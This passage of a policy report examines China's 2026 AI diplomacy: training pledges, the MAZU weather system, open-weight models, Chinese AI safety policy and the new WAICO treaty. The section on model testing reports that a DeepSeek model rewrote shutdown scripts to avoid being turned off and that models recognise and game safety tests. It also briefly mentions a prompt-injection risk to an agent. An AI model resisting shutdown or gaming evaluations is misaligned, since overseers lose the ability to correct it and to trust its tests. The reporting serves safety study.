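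A single company, Huawei, signed an agreement with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, four times Xi's total, according to Yao's report from Fudan University. Huawei has a commercial motive, because people who learn on its equipment may later buy it. A small government programme can still matter, because training a dozen officials who are about to write their country's AI law could have more influence than training thousands of students.

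China had been running courses for almost two years when Xi made the pledge.

| Date | Course | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First capacity-building workshop, Shanghai | Not stated | Nearly 40 countries |
| May 2025 | Second workshop, Tsinghua University, Beijing | 6 days | 37 people from 35 countries |
| October 2025 | Third workshop, Shanghai | Not stated | 38 people from 21 countries |
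| April 2026 | Science ministry course on AI, Shanghai | 15 days | 21 people from 12 countries |
| September 2026 | Science ministry course on AI and power grids, Shanghai | 17 days | 23 people from Oman and Jordan |
| September 2026 | Fourth workshop, Peking University, Beijing | 6 days | More than 30 countries |

The figures for the second workshop are from China Daily (2025), the third from Yao, and the fourth from the business news outlet Yicai (2026). The list is incomplete. The Fudan fellow mentions further courses in 2026 for Southeast Asian, Central Asian and Arab countries, and Yao reports that Chinese institutions helped train a first group of 125 teachers in Colombia.

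It is unclear whether China kept Wang's promise of ten workshops and seminars. The Foreign Ministry's numbered series had reached only three by the end of 2025, and the ministry described the third as a step in carrying out the 2024 plan. Courses run by other ministries could make up the difference, but the Fudan fellow, looking back in June 2026, mentioned only "several" workshops.

Legal Daily (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, presented the fourth workshop as the first step towards the 5,000 places. At about 38 participants per workshop, China would need 26 workshops a year, or one every two weeks, to fill 1,000 places. The series has so far averaged two a year. The ministry will therefore have to count other courses, some of which already existed. The April course belonged to a science ministry programme for developing countries that was running before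 Xi spoke. If places on such programmes count towards the 5,000, the pledge will add fewer than 5,000 new ones.

The same course can also count toward several announcements. Jiang (2026), in China Science Daily, describes the course for Oman and Jordan both as part of the science ministry's programme and as carrying out the spirit of the WAICO treaty. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee of the UN's intellectual property agency, told the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN that the training figure was "a real number that will have to be met" (Wu, 2026). Outsiders can check whether it has been met only if China publishes which courses it counts.

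Eighteen lecturers taught the April course, on subjects including steelmaking, health care, seismic surveys and technical standards, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). At least five of the lecturers worked for companies, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the model developer MiniMax. An associate dean of Fudan's School of Marxism spoke about AI and China's model of government. Participants also visited Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The course combined technical teaching with a showcase for Chinese companies and institutions, which is common in training that governments offer to foreigners.

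When Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, opened the fourth workshop, he said that capacity building should give developing countries the underlying ability to develop on their own. A week of lectures and visits is unlikely to do that by itself, and Yao's report also warns against stopping at short-term training. The course for Oman and Jordan may have a more lasting effect, because its organizers wrote 11 textbooks that the University of Nizwa in Oman and Jordanian institutions are to use in their own teaching. A record of what former participants did a year or two later, such as drafting a regulation or starting a course at home, would be better evidence of lasting benefit.

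### Centres with six regional groups

The partners for the centres are BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, the African Union, the Arab League, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States. Xi did not announce where the centres would be, who would pay for them or when they would open.

At least two of the six promised centres build on earlier work. Xi told the BRICS summit in Kazan in October 2024 that China had recently set up an AI development and cooperation centre with the group. Yao reports that a forum between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization had already released a plan for an application centre, which would work on digital infrastructure, industry and training. Renaming or enlarging these could help their users, but the six centres may not all be new.

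China runs a smaller centre with Laos that shows what the regional centres might do. It works on computing facilities, training and a Lao-language model, LaoAI, which was released in September 2025. Languages with relatively few speakers attract little commercial investment, so a public project can fill a gap. A centre for all of Africa would have to choose among many more languages and needs.

Access to the centres depends on which groups a country belongs to. Egypt is a member of the African Union, the Arab League and BRICS, so it could use three centres. Indonesia could use two. Solomon Islands and Fiji belong to none of the six groups, although small island states have some of the greatest need for outside help. The centres are therefore club goods, and eligibility matches China's existing diplomatic partnerships more closely than it matches need.

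### MAZU, the weather-warning system

MAZU shares its name with the Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors. The China Meteorological Administration developed it to warn of several kinds of dangerous weather, and offers both a cloud service and versions adapted to a particular country. It is the offer with the most evidence of delivery. Yao gives these figures for April 2026:

- Seven countries, including Pakistan and Solomon Islands, had the system in place.
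- More than 40 countries used applications through the cloud.
- 153 countries and regions received Chinese weather data products.
- Training had reached people from 89 countries and regions.

These figures make Xi's promise hard to interpret. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China will "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU. If using the cloud service is enough, China had passed that number three months before the speech. *中国为世界拿出了一张AI机遇清单* (2026), from China News Service, gives the Chinese phrase as 落地应用, which is closer to "put into practical operation". If that means a full installation, the promise is ambitious, because China still had 23 countries to go.

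China's science ministry leads a related project that aims to bring AI forecasting to at least six countries and warnings to 10 million people. The population target is more informative than the number of countries, because a country could be counted even if the system reached only the capital's weather office and few people received warnings.

China News Service reports that Mohammed Ali, a dock worker at the Doraleh port in Djibouti, now learns of extreme weather 24 hours ahead through MAZU's text messages and display screens. That is enough time to secure cranes and move cargo. But this is one worker's experience, and the state news agency published it to promote Xi's offers three days after his speech. Judging how well MAZU works would require comparing its warnings with the weather that followed, counting the false alarms, and checking whether it outperformed the forecasts Djibouti already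 had.

China probably bears most of the cost of developing the MAZU warning system, though Xi did not explain how it would share local costs such as sensors and staff. Because China also chooses its partners, MAZU is a form of aid between countries, although a broadcast warning is a public good within the country that receives it. China could end the cloud service or stop sending data, which would be a serious loss for a country with no other modern system. However, weather services also exchange data through the World Meteorological Organization, and governments can use MAZU alongside other forecasts.

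### Computing power

Poor countries probably lack computing power more than anything else on the list. According to World Bank figures cited by China News Service, low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, and high-income countries produce 87 per cent of AI models.

China's July plan offers developing countries *puhui* (普惠) computing services. Official translations use "inclusive", but the Chinese word also suggests a price that ordinary users can afford, as in the Chinese term for small loans and bank accounts for poor people, so the services may be cheap rather than free. The plan does not set a price, an amount of computing or a rule for choosing users.

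Even a small share of China's computing capacity would help developing countries. The Fudan fellow puts the country's computing power for AI at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). One per cent of that would roughly equal 16,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, if China measures computing power in the usual way. But Chinese companies need that capacity themselves. *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) reports that American export controls have left them short of advanced chips. China therefore has more to lose by giving away computing time than by giving away models.

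Yao's report includes the data centres that Chinese companies are building abroad in its account of AI as an international public good, but these are commercial projects. Tencent plans to invest more than $150 million in Saudi Arabia, and Alibaba has opened a second data centre in Dubai. Both places are rich, and customers will pay for what they use. Cambodia is a partial exception, since a local company has used Huawei's technology to build a cloud service for government departments and banks. The commercial projects may benefit their customers, but they don't show that China has begun to supply affordable computing to poor countries.

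### Open-weight models

Chinese companies have delivered more here than the government has under any of its own offers. By February 2026 Alibaba had published more than 400 models in its Qwen series, according to Yao. Users had downloaded them over a billion times from Hugging Face, the main international site for sharing models, and had made more than 200,000 modified versions.

The billion downloads count some users more than once, because one developer may download several sizes of the same model and automatic systems often fetch the files again each time they start. The total also includes downloads in rich countries and China itself, so it doesn't measure how much people in poorer countries use Qwen. The number of modified versions is somewhat better evidence, because someone had to work on each one, though many are small experiments.

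Developers in Africa and Southeast Asia have built AI tools on Chinese open models. A team in Uganda built Sunflower on Qwen 3 to cover 31 local languages, for use in health care, education and public services. In Malaysia, NurAI uses Chinese open models to answer questions on subjects such as Islamic law and finance. Singapore, a rich country in a mostly poorer region, used Qwen to build a model for Southeast Asian languages that runs on ordinary consumer devices. These projects show that local developers found the models worth building on, but Yao does not report how many people use the results or whether they work better than the alternatives.

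The companies paid to train these models, and users pay for chips and electricity. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden University, told Zheng that China hopes this will create overseas markets for its technology. That motive does not make the models less useful to a developer in Kampala, but it means the supply depends on companies continuing to find it worthwhile to provide them.

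### Who pays and who can take it back

Only the open-weight models come close to the economist's idea of a public good in the hands of whoever receives them.

| Offer | Who pays | Who may use it | Who can withdraw it | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training places | Probably Chinese ministries; travel costs unclear | People from developing countries whom the organizers accept | China, until the course is over | Private good, given as aid |
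| Regional centres | Not announced | Probably members of the six groups | China or the regional group | Club good |
| MAZU | China for development; local costs unclear | Partner countries, then anyone who receives a warning | China, for the cloud service and data | Aid between countries; public good within them |
| Affordable computing | Not announced | Developing countries, without further rules | The owner of the data centre | Private good, perhaps subsidized |
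| Open-weight models | Companies for training, users for running them | Almost anyone with suitable hardware | Nobody for released versions; the company for later ones | Close to a public good |

A training place is also safe from withdrawal in one respect, because nobody can take back what a participant has learned.

### The dependence argument

Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at Trivium China, expects open models to increase reliance on China. In *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments DigiChina published after the conference, she calls the models' popularity a rare opportunity to cultivate "global dependency on the Chinese stack". The stack is everything an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

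According to this argument, a developer in a poor country chooses a Chinese model because it is free and good and has few cheap, open American alternatives. The developer then builds products around it and trains staff to use it. When the business grows, it buys the cloud services and chips that suit the model best, which may also be Chinese. By then, switching suppliers would take a lot of time and money. Schaefer sees WAICO as another way to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

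Zheng reports that DeepSeek's models, Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 are released under the MIT licence, which lets people download, change, distribute and sell them. Under this licence, a Kenyan company can keep a copy of a model on its own computers, retrain it in Swahili and run it on American chips.

A downloaded model is safer in one way than a subscription to a closed one, because users keep their copy even if the model is withdrawn. When the US government withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, customers could not keep a copy. A government worried about foreign control could reasonably prefer a Chinese model it has downloaded over a subscription to an American one.

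Singapore's experience also supports the reply. Its national programme built an earlier version of its language model on Llama, from the American company Meta, and later switched to Qwen. Developers who can make that switch can also move from Qwen to another model. Singapore has more money and engineers than most countries, though, so a team in Laos might find the same change much harder.

A university can run a small model on its own machines, but most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 will rent access from a hosting company, which can raise its price or close their accounts. Because the weights are open, Indian or European companies can host the same model as well as Chinese ones, and competition among hosts gives users some protection.

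Schaefer's argument is stronger for future models than for those already released. A 2026 model may translate documents well for years, but it will fall behind newer ones, and a developer who wants the next version depends on the Chinese company to publish it. Creemers adds that Chinese models' weights are more open than their source. Without the original training data and code, a user can adapt a model but cannot rebuild it or fully trace the reasons for its answers.

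She is also right to look at the whole stack. In Malaysia, according to Yao, the company Skyvast Cloud runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese AI chips. To switch suppliers, it could easily install another model, but new chips would be expensive and it might have to rewrite its software. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told Zheng that the real competition is over which parts of the American and Chinese stacks developing countries adopt. He thinks China has a large advantage because its products cost less and Huawei has already built much of the digital infrastructure in many of these countries.

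So dependence is likely to come mainly from data centres, chips and maintenance contracts, with free models attracting customers to them. It would help to test this by measuring how many users of Chinese models also buy Chinese cloud services or chips, and what it costs customers to switch to another supplier. If most Ugandan and Malaysian developers ran Qwen on American hardware, the popularity of Chinese models would give China much less power than Schaefer expects.

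### Whether the releases will continue

Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best models. Schaefer gives two reasons that others had raised before Xi's speech. Large models cost so much to train that companies may need to charge for them, and more capable models are riskier to release because anyone can misuse them. She takes Xi's support for open source as a sign that China is not ready to give it up, but expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

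Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, notes in the same collection that media reports pointed to possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open models. She could not tell whether the officials behind the idea feared unsafe AI or the loss of Chinese know-how to foreign competitors. She wrote in the days after the July conference, when this was still an "emerging discussion" and had not led to a rule.

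The effect of any limits on developing countries would depend on the reason for them. A safety rule might delay only the most capable models, which few of these countries have the hardware to run. A rule against leaking know-how could also cover smaller models, including the kind that Ugandan and Lao developers use. Either rule could build on the July action plan, which proposes that countries jointly write a compliance system and safety guidelines for open source. Copies that developers had already downloaded would keep working, but they might have to wait for the next version, pay for it or find another supplier.

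## How the forums deal with AI risk

Chinese officials regularly ask countries to keep AI under human control but seldom explain what that would require of developers. Scientists who meet around the Shanghai conference have been more specific, and some Chinese companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can only partly check those promises, because most Chinese developers publish little about their tests.

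### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that it can refer to extreme risks, to cybersecurity or to keeping politically sensitive content out of a chatbot's answers. Xi's 2026 phrase "secure and controllable" is similarly vague. Party leaders had used such phrases for years, and Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over the technology.

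The more precise idea that AI must stay "under human control" came from experts. A committee advising China's science ministry included it in a set of ethical norms in September 2021, and Xi's 2023 initiative repeated it almost word for word. The committee's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also co-wrote an October 2023 paper with AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of the possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity". So at least one person behind the phrase was worried about very powerful systems, though Xi may have meant something else by it.

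Chinese diplomats were using similar language. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, China's ambassador called for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The statement appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection compiled by MIRI, an American institute that studies extreme risks from AI.

In July 2024 the Shanghai Declaration dealt mainly with data security, privacy and the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. Later that month, the Communist Party's leadership called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in a policy document that it issues every five years. Sheehan infers from the context that the leadership was probably thinking of large-scale dangers to the public. The phrase follows food safety, drug safety and biosecurity in a passage on public safety, while a separate section covers AI-generated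 content.

Premier Li Qiang told the 2025 conference that countries had to weigh AI's development against its security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, wrote in *Special Edition*, its newsletter on the conference, that the safety proposals in that day's action plan were detailed but that it was unclear how anyone would carry them out.

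The most specific official language comes from TC260, the Chinese committee that writes cybersecurity standards. In the 2025 version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, TC260 warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) welcomed the admission but was not satisfied with the remedy, which was only to better assess how security flaws spread from open-source models.

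### "Loss of control" in Xi's speech

In July 2026 Xi asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously and to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Inherent risks (内生, *neisheng*) come from the technology itself, such as a model producing made-up facts or carrying out a task in a way its developers never intended. Secondary risks (衍生, *yansheng*, also translated as "derivative") come from its use, such as job losses.

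Arcesati believes this was the first time Xi had mentioned loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had used the expression about future technologies in general. She warns that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot that never criticizes the Party is controllable in the political sense, even if it deceives its users about whether it has finished a task. Obeying users can also conflict with political control, as when an assistant helps a citizen write a banned pamphlet.

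She sees the reference to inherent risks as a hint that Xi may be worried about flaws in the design of models. But she is not sure that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' concern about alignment, which is whether a system pursues the goals people intend. An essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, took a broader view of human control that included preserving people's judgement and power. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more critical, arguing that some of what the Chinese state calls safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

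Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu says Chinese leaders used to mention safety late in a speech or in a list of other subjects. This time Xi gave it prominence, and he had also discussed it at a national science conference a few days earlier. In her view, officials treated the safety of large models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China needs to address other countries' concerns if it wants to lead. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

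*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the differing impressions of two other visitors to the conference. Paul Triolo called Xi's remarks groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher's joke that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the companies' priorities. He advises foreigners to propose cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI, because warnings about runaway systems are unlikely to win support.

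Both impressions could be accurate, since a leader can change his language long before companies change their research. Some official follow-ups came in September 2026. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the AI regulator flagged loss of control and the combination of AI and biology early in the month, and TC260 issued a third version of its framework later that month. The framework is weak evidence of the speech's influence, however, because the committee updates it every year and had probably begun work on this version before July.

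### What scientists and companies have signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring senior Chinese and Western scientists together outside government. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) who teaches at Tsinghua, has been the leading Chinese participant since the first meeting in October 2023. In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai, the week the World AI Conference opened. It warned in a statement that some AI systems already showed an ability and a tendency to undermine their developers' attempts to control them.

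| Document | Who signed | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement of the International Dialogues, March 2024 | Yao and other scientists; the chief executive of Zhipu | Red lines against AI that copies itself without approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | Zhipu and leading foreign developers | Published safety frameworks, with limits beyond which a company would not release a model |
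| Chinese AI safety commitments, December 2024, renewed July 2025 | 17 Chinese companies at first; DeepSeek absent from the renewal | Safety teams, testing, data protection, more openness |
| Shanghai statement of the International Dialogues, July 2025 | More than 20 experts, including Hinton, Yao and Stuart Russell | Outside testing before release, red lines that others can verify, more research on safe design |

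The scientists signed as individuals, so their statements bind no government or laboratory. The statements have more influence in China than a similar letter might elsewhere, because Chinese ministries often draw their advisers from universities, while company heads play a smaller part in public policy debates. The scientists also disagree. At the 2024 conference, Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Gao Wen of Peking University described human-level AI as a distant prospect, although he had co-written a 2021 paper warning that a self-improving system would be catastrophic by default.

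The companies made firmer promises but have not kept all of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and companies elsewhere had a patchy record too. The renewed Chinese commitments added only slightly more on frontier risks, the dangers from the most capable models.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released alongside the 2025 conference, sets out in more detail what developers should do. It covers seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication, and has developers measure each against two thresholds, a "yellow line" and a "red line". Below the yellow line, developers can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and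 controlled release. Above the red line, they should stop developing or deploying the model. In the laboratory's first round of tests, no model crossed the red line.

The framework had two authors and no signatories, so its effect depends on whether developers adopt it. The laboratory also trains its own models. Triolo thinks this gives its staff the skill to evaluate others' systems, but also means the laboratory could be judging its competitors. He found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a private company's model before release.

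### Safety sessions and the Chinese safety network

Safety has become more visible at the conference since 2024. That year, Concordia AI held a forum on the subject, and Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*. The report proposed that governments pay for tools to assess risks and share those tools internationally. Published tests would also be public goods in the economic sense.

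In 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. At a forum in 2026, Bengio, Zhou, Xue and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, discussed open-weight models and AI that improves itself. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, reported that attention had shifted that year from harmful text toward autonomous systems.

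The association dates from February 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which published the first full study of it, its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. Unlike the British institute, which is a government body with its own testing staff, the association is a network of existing organizations. Triolo sees an informal division of labour among Chinese institutions, in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds testing tools while researchers in Beijing work on which risks to test for and how to govern them.

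This arrangement makes it easy for China to send experts to international meetings, but it does not specify who could stop a dangerous release. A foreign institute that found a serious flaw in a Chinese model could tell the association, but the association has no known power to order the developer to fix it.

### The initiative on AI agents

On the day of Xi's speech, the Cyberspace Administration and other organizations proposed an initiative on AI agents. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* (2026) describes agents as software systems that carry out tasks, make decisions or interact with other systems under limited direct supervision. For example, an agent might book a trip by contacting an airline's agent and a hotel's.

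The nonbinding Global Cooperation Initiative on Mutual Trust, Interconnection and Interoperability of Intelligent Agents aims mainly to let agents from different companies and countries work together. To do this, it proposes common ways of identifying agents, shared technical interfaces and communication rules. It also calls for cybersecurity and ethical safeguards when people design, deploy and operate agents, and for clearer rules on moving data across borders. Developing countries would receive technical help, money and training, though CADE's summary gives no amounts.

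Johanna Costigan of DigiChina places the section on "respecting diverse governance models" among China's appeals to countries outside the West. The principle could be hard to apply to agents. One government might require every agent to carry its owner's real name and keep a record of each conversation, while another bans this to protect privacy. Somebody must then decide whose rule applies when agents from the two countries deal with each other. A common identification system that helps investigators trace a fraudulent agent could also help a government trace its critics.

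China had already started to regulate agents at home. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and two other agencies issued guidelines on them. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) describes these as China's first to treat agents as a subject in their own right. That March, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the national cybersecurity emergency team had warned that hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, leak its user's data. The Ministry of State Security then issued guidance called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual".

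TC260 has since proposed eight standards for agents, six of them for the next year or two. Its report deals mostly with leaks, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another, but it also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* takes these as a sign of some concern about losing control. They would apply even if officials never agreed on whether runaway AI is likely, because an operator needs to be able to shut off an agent that keeps making bad payments, whatever the cause.

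### What Chinese developers test

Chinese law already requires companies to test chatbots before offering them to the public, but mainly for forbidden content. Under the standard TC260-003, a developer must put at least 1,000 questions to the model and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of them. A company could pass without learning whether its model would help with a cyberattack.

Official testing is slowly expanding to cover more risks. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a benchmark for problems such as data leaks and invented facts. Another state-backed benchmark now covers some frontier risks. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger was unlikely in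 the near term.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent source for a comparison with developers elsewhere. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies from A to F. The table includes three of the six areas.

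| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Britain and United States | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | C- | F |
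| xAI | United States | F | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F | F |

All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. They did better on current harms, which is based largely on how models perform in safety tests. Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of Meta, xAI and Mistral in that area. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework. The reviewers called the companies' habit of leaving the most serious risks to government guidance "complete passivity".

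The grades partly measure openness, because the institute relied mainly on public information and only Z.ai among the Chinese companies answered its questionnaire. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would do badly. The institute tried to reduce any bias by giving reviewers an explanation of China's regulations, but it could not see private tests.

Chinese developers publish few safety results for their models. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found safety results for only 31 specific models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), and nine of these had results available by the day of release. The count must include many small or specialized models that do not need a long safety report, and it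 has no matching figure for American companies. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish test results with each major new model, and nine cases in more than five years is very few for an industry of this size.

Some Chinese developers blame a shortage of chips for their limited testing. Several people told Graylin that if the United States cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories buy more computing power, because laboratories without enough of it are more likely to cut corners. The complaint is partly reasonable, since tests do need computing time. But a chip shortage can't explain why a company would withhold the results of tests it has already run.

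### One model examined in detail

DeepSeek recently commissioned a much fuller examination, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which appeared in November. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed beforehand, and DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. The researchers tested the model for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control, with and without guardrails, the extra protections an operator can put around a model. They compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

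DeepSeek's model had weaker dangerous abilities than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help users find and exploit flaws in software, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. When the researchers attacked its safeguards, changing their prompts as they went, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

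In tests of loss of control, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails, and in 12 per cent with them. This difference matters for an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can run it without guardrails. Concordia AI urges caution about these results, since the model often identified the situation as a test and may have behaved differently than it would in real use.

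Other Chinese models also have this problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no awareness of being tested to showing nearly as much as American models within a few months. Publishing more test results will therefore help less than it once would have, unless the tests also improve.

If 0813 stands for 13 August, users had the model for about three months before the assessment came out. The Shanghai statement calls for outside testing before release, so DeepSeek met only part of that request. Z.ai came closer that August with GLM-5.3, which is good at finding security flaws. The company limited the most sensitive functions to approved security partners and delayed publishing the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,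 Cybersecurity* that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

### Does wider attendance help safety?

Supporters of the Shanghai forums can argue that the forums reach governments absent from most Western-led meetings on AI. That reach could matter for safety because criminals can run an open-weight model almost anywhere, so police and regulators in every country may have to deal with its misuse. But some poorer countries also take part in other work on AI safety. Over 30 countries and international organizations, including Kenya, Nigeria, Indonesia and China, nominated experts to advise on the 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2026).

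The conference probably helps safety mainly by bringing foreign researchers together with the Chinese scientists, companies and officials who influence some of the world's most capable models. A meeting without China's developers could not provide that contact. Three American specialists in security and AI policy, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, wrote in *Ahead of Beijing* that they planned to use the July conference to deepen their work on loss of control.

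Critics can argue that the focus on development crowds out attention to risk. Xi's offers to developing countries in July included no money or staff for testing AI, and the cooperation plan issued the same day devotes two of its eight areas to safety and ethics. Scholars and advisers in China often repeat the Party's saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

Many governments want development first, whoever organizes the meeting. Participants sent in more than 1,500 submissions before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Graylin reports that most non-government groups put safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. Safety sessions in Shanghai have grown along with the offers of development support. A country that receives free computing and training can still learn to test models, and some of the 5,000 training places could go to people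 who would do this testing.

The two aims conflict more directly when safety would mean slowing AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would need China's cooperation. An analyst at the research firm Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. By July, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, but the Future of Life Institute found that their proposals would take effect only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

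## The World AI Cooperation Organization and its design

WAICO went from a proposal in a speech to a signed treaty in less than a year. The treaty gives it broad purposes and a simple structure, and leaves most practical decisions to a council of member states that could not meet until the treaty took effect.

### From proposal to 37 signatures

Li Qiang proposed the organization at the WAIC on 26 July 2025, with Shanghai as its intended headquarters. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* describes a platform that would link supply and demand for AI across countries, remove barriers to the movement of talent, data and technology, and help developing countries build capacity. Xi promoted the plan to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*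 (2026) reports that by June 2026 China was preparing to launch it and inviting all parties to join.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted 12 Asian and 10 African states among the 29 founders. Eight more states followed two weeks later. SESEC lists all 37 and counts Russia as part of Asia.

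| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (north to south) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
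| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Thailand is not on the list, although its prime minister spoke at the opening of the conference the day after the ceremony.

SESEC writes that the eight later states "acceded", but the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) reports that they signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) also reports that ministers from Brunei and Togo and diplomats from Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed the treaty. The difference matters because accession, like ratification, is a state's consent to be bound, and eight accessions would have been more than enough to bring the treaty into force.

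SESEC reports that a Chinese science exchange centre estimates the 37 states have nearly half of the world's territory and population. National statistics suggest a lower share, about two-fifths of each. More than 40% of the people in these states live in China.

### What the organization is for

Magliveras has gone through the treaty article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, to expand international cooperation under fair conditions, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 limits its work to civilian AI, so members cannot use it to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. The same article lists what the organization will do:

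- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- support capacity building;
- align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and build consensus on policy;
- encourage joint research and open-source development;
- promote global AI governance that converges with the work of the United Nations;
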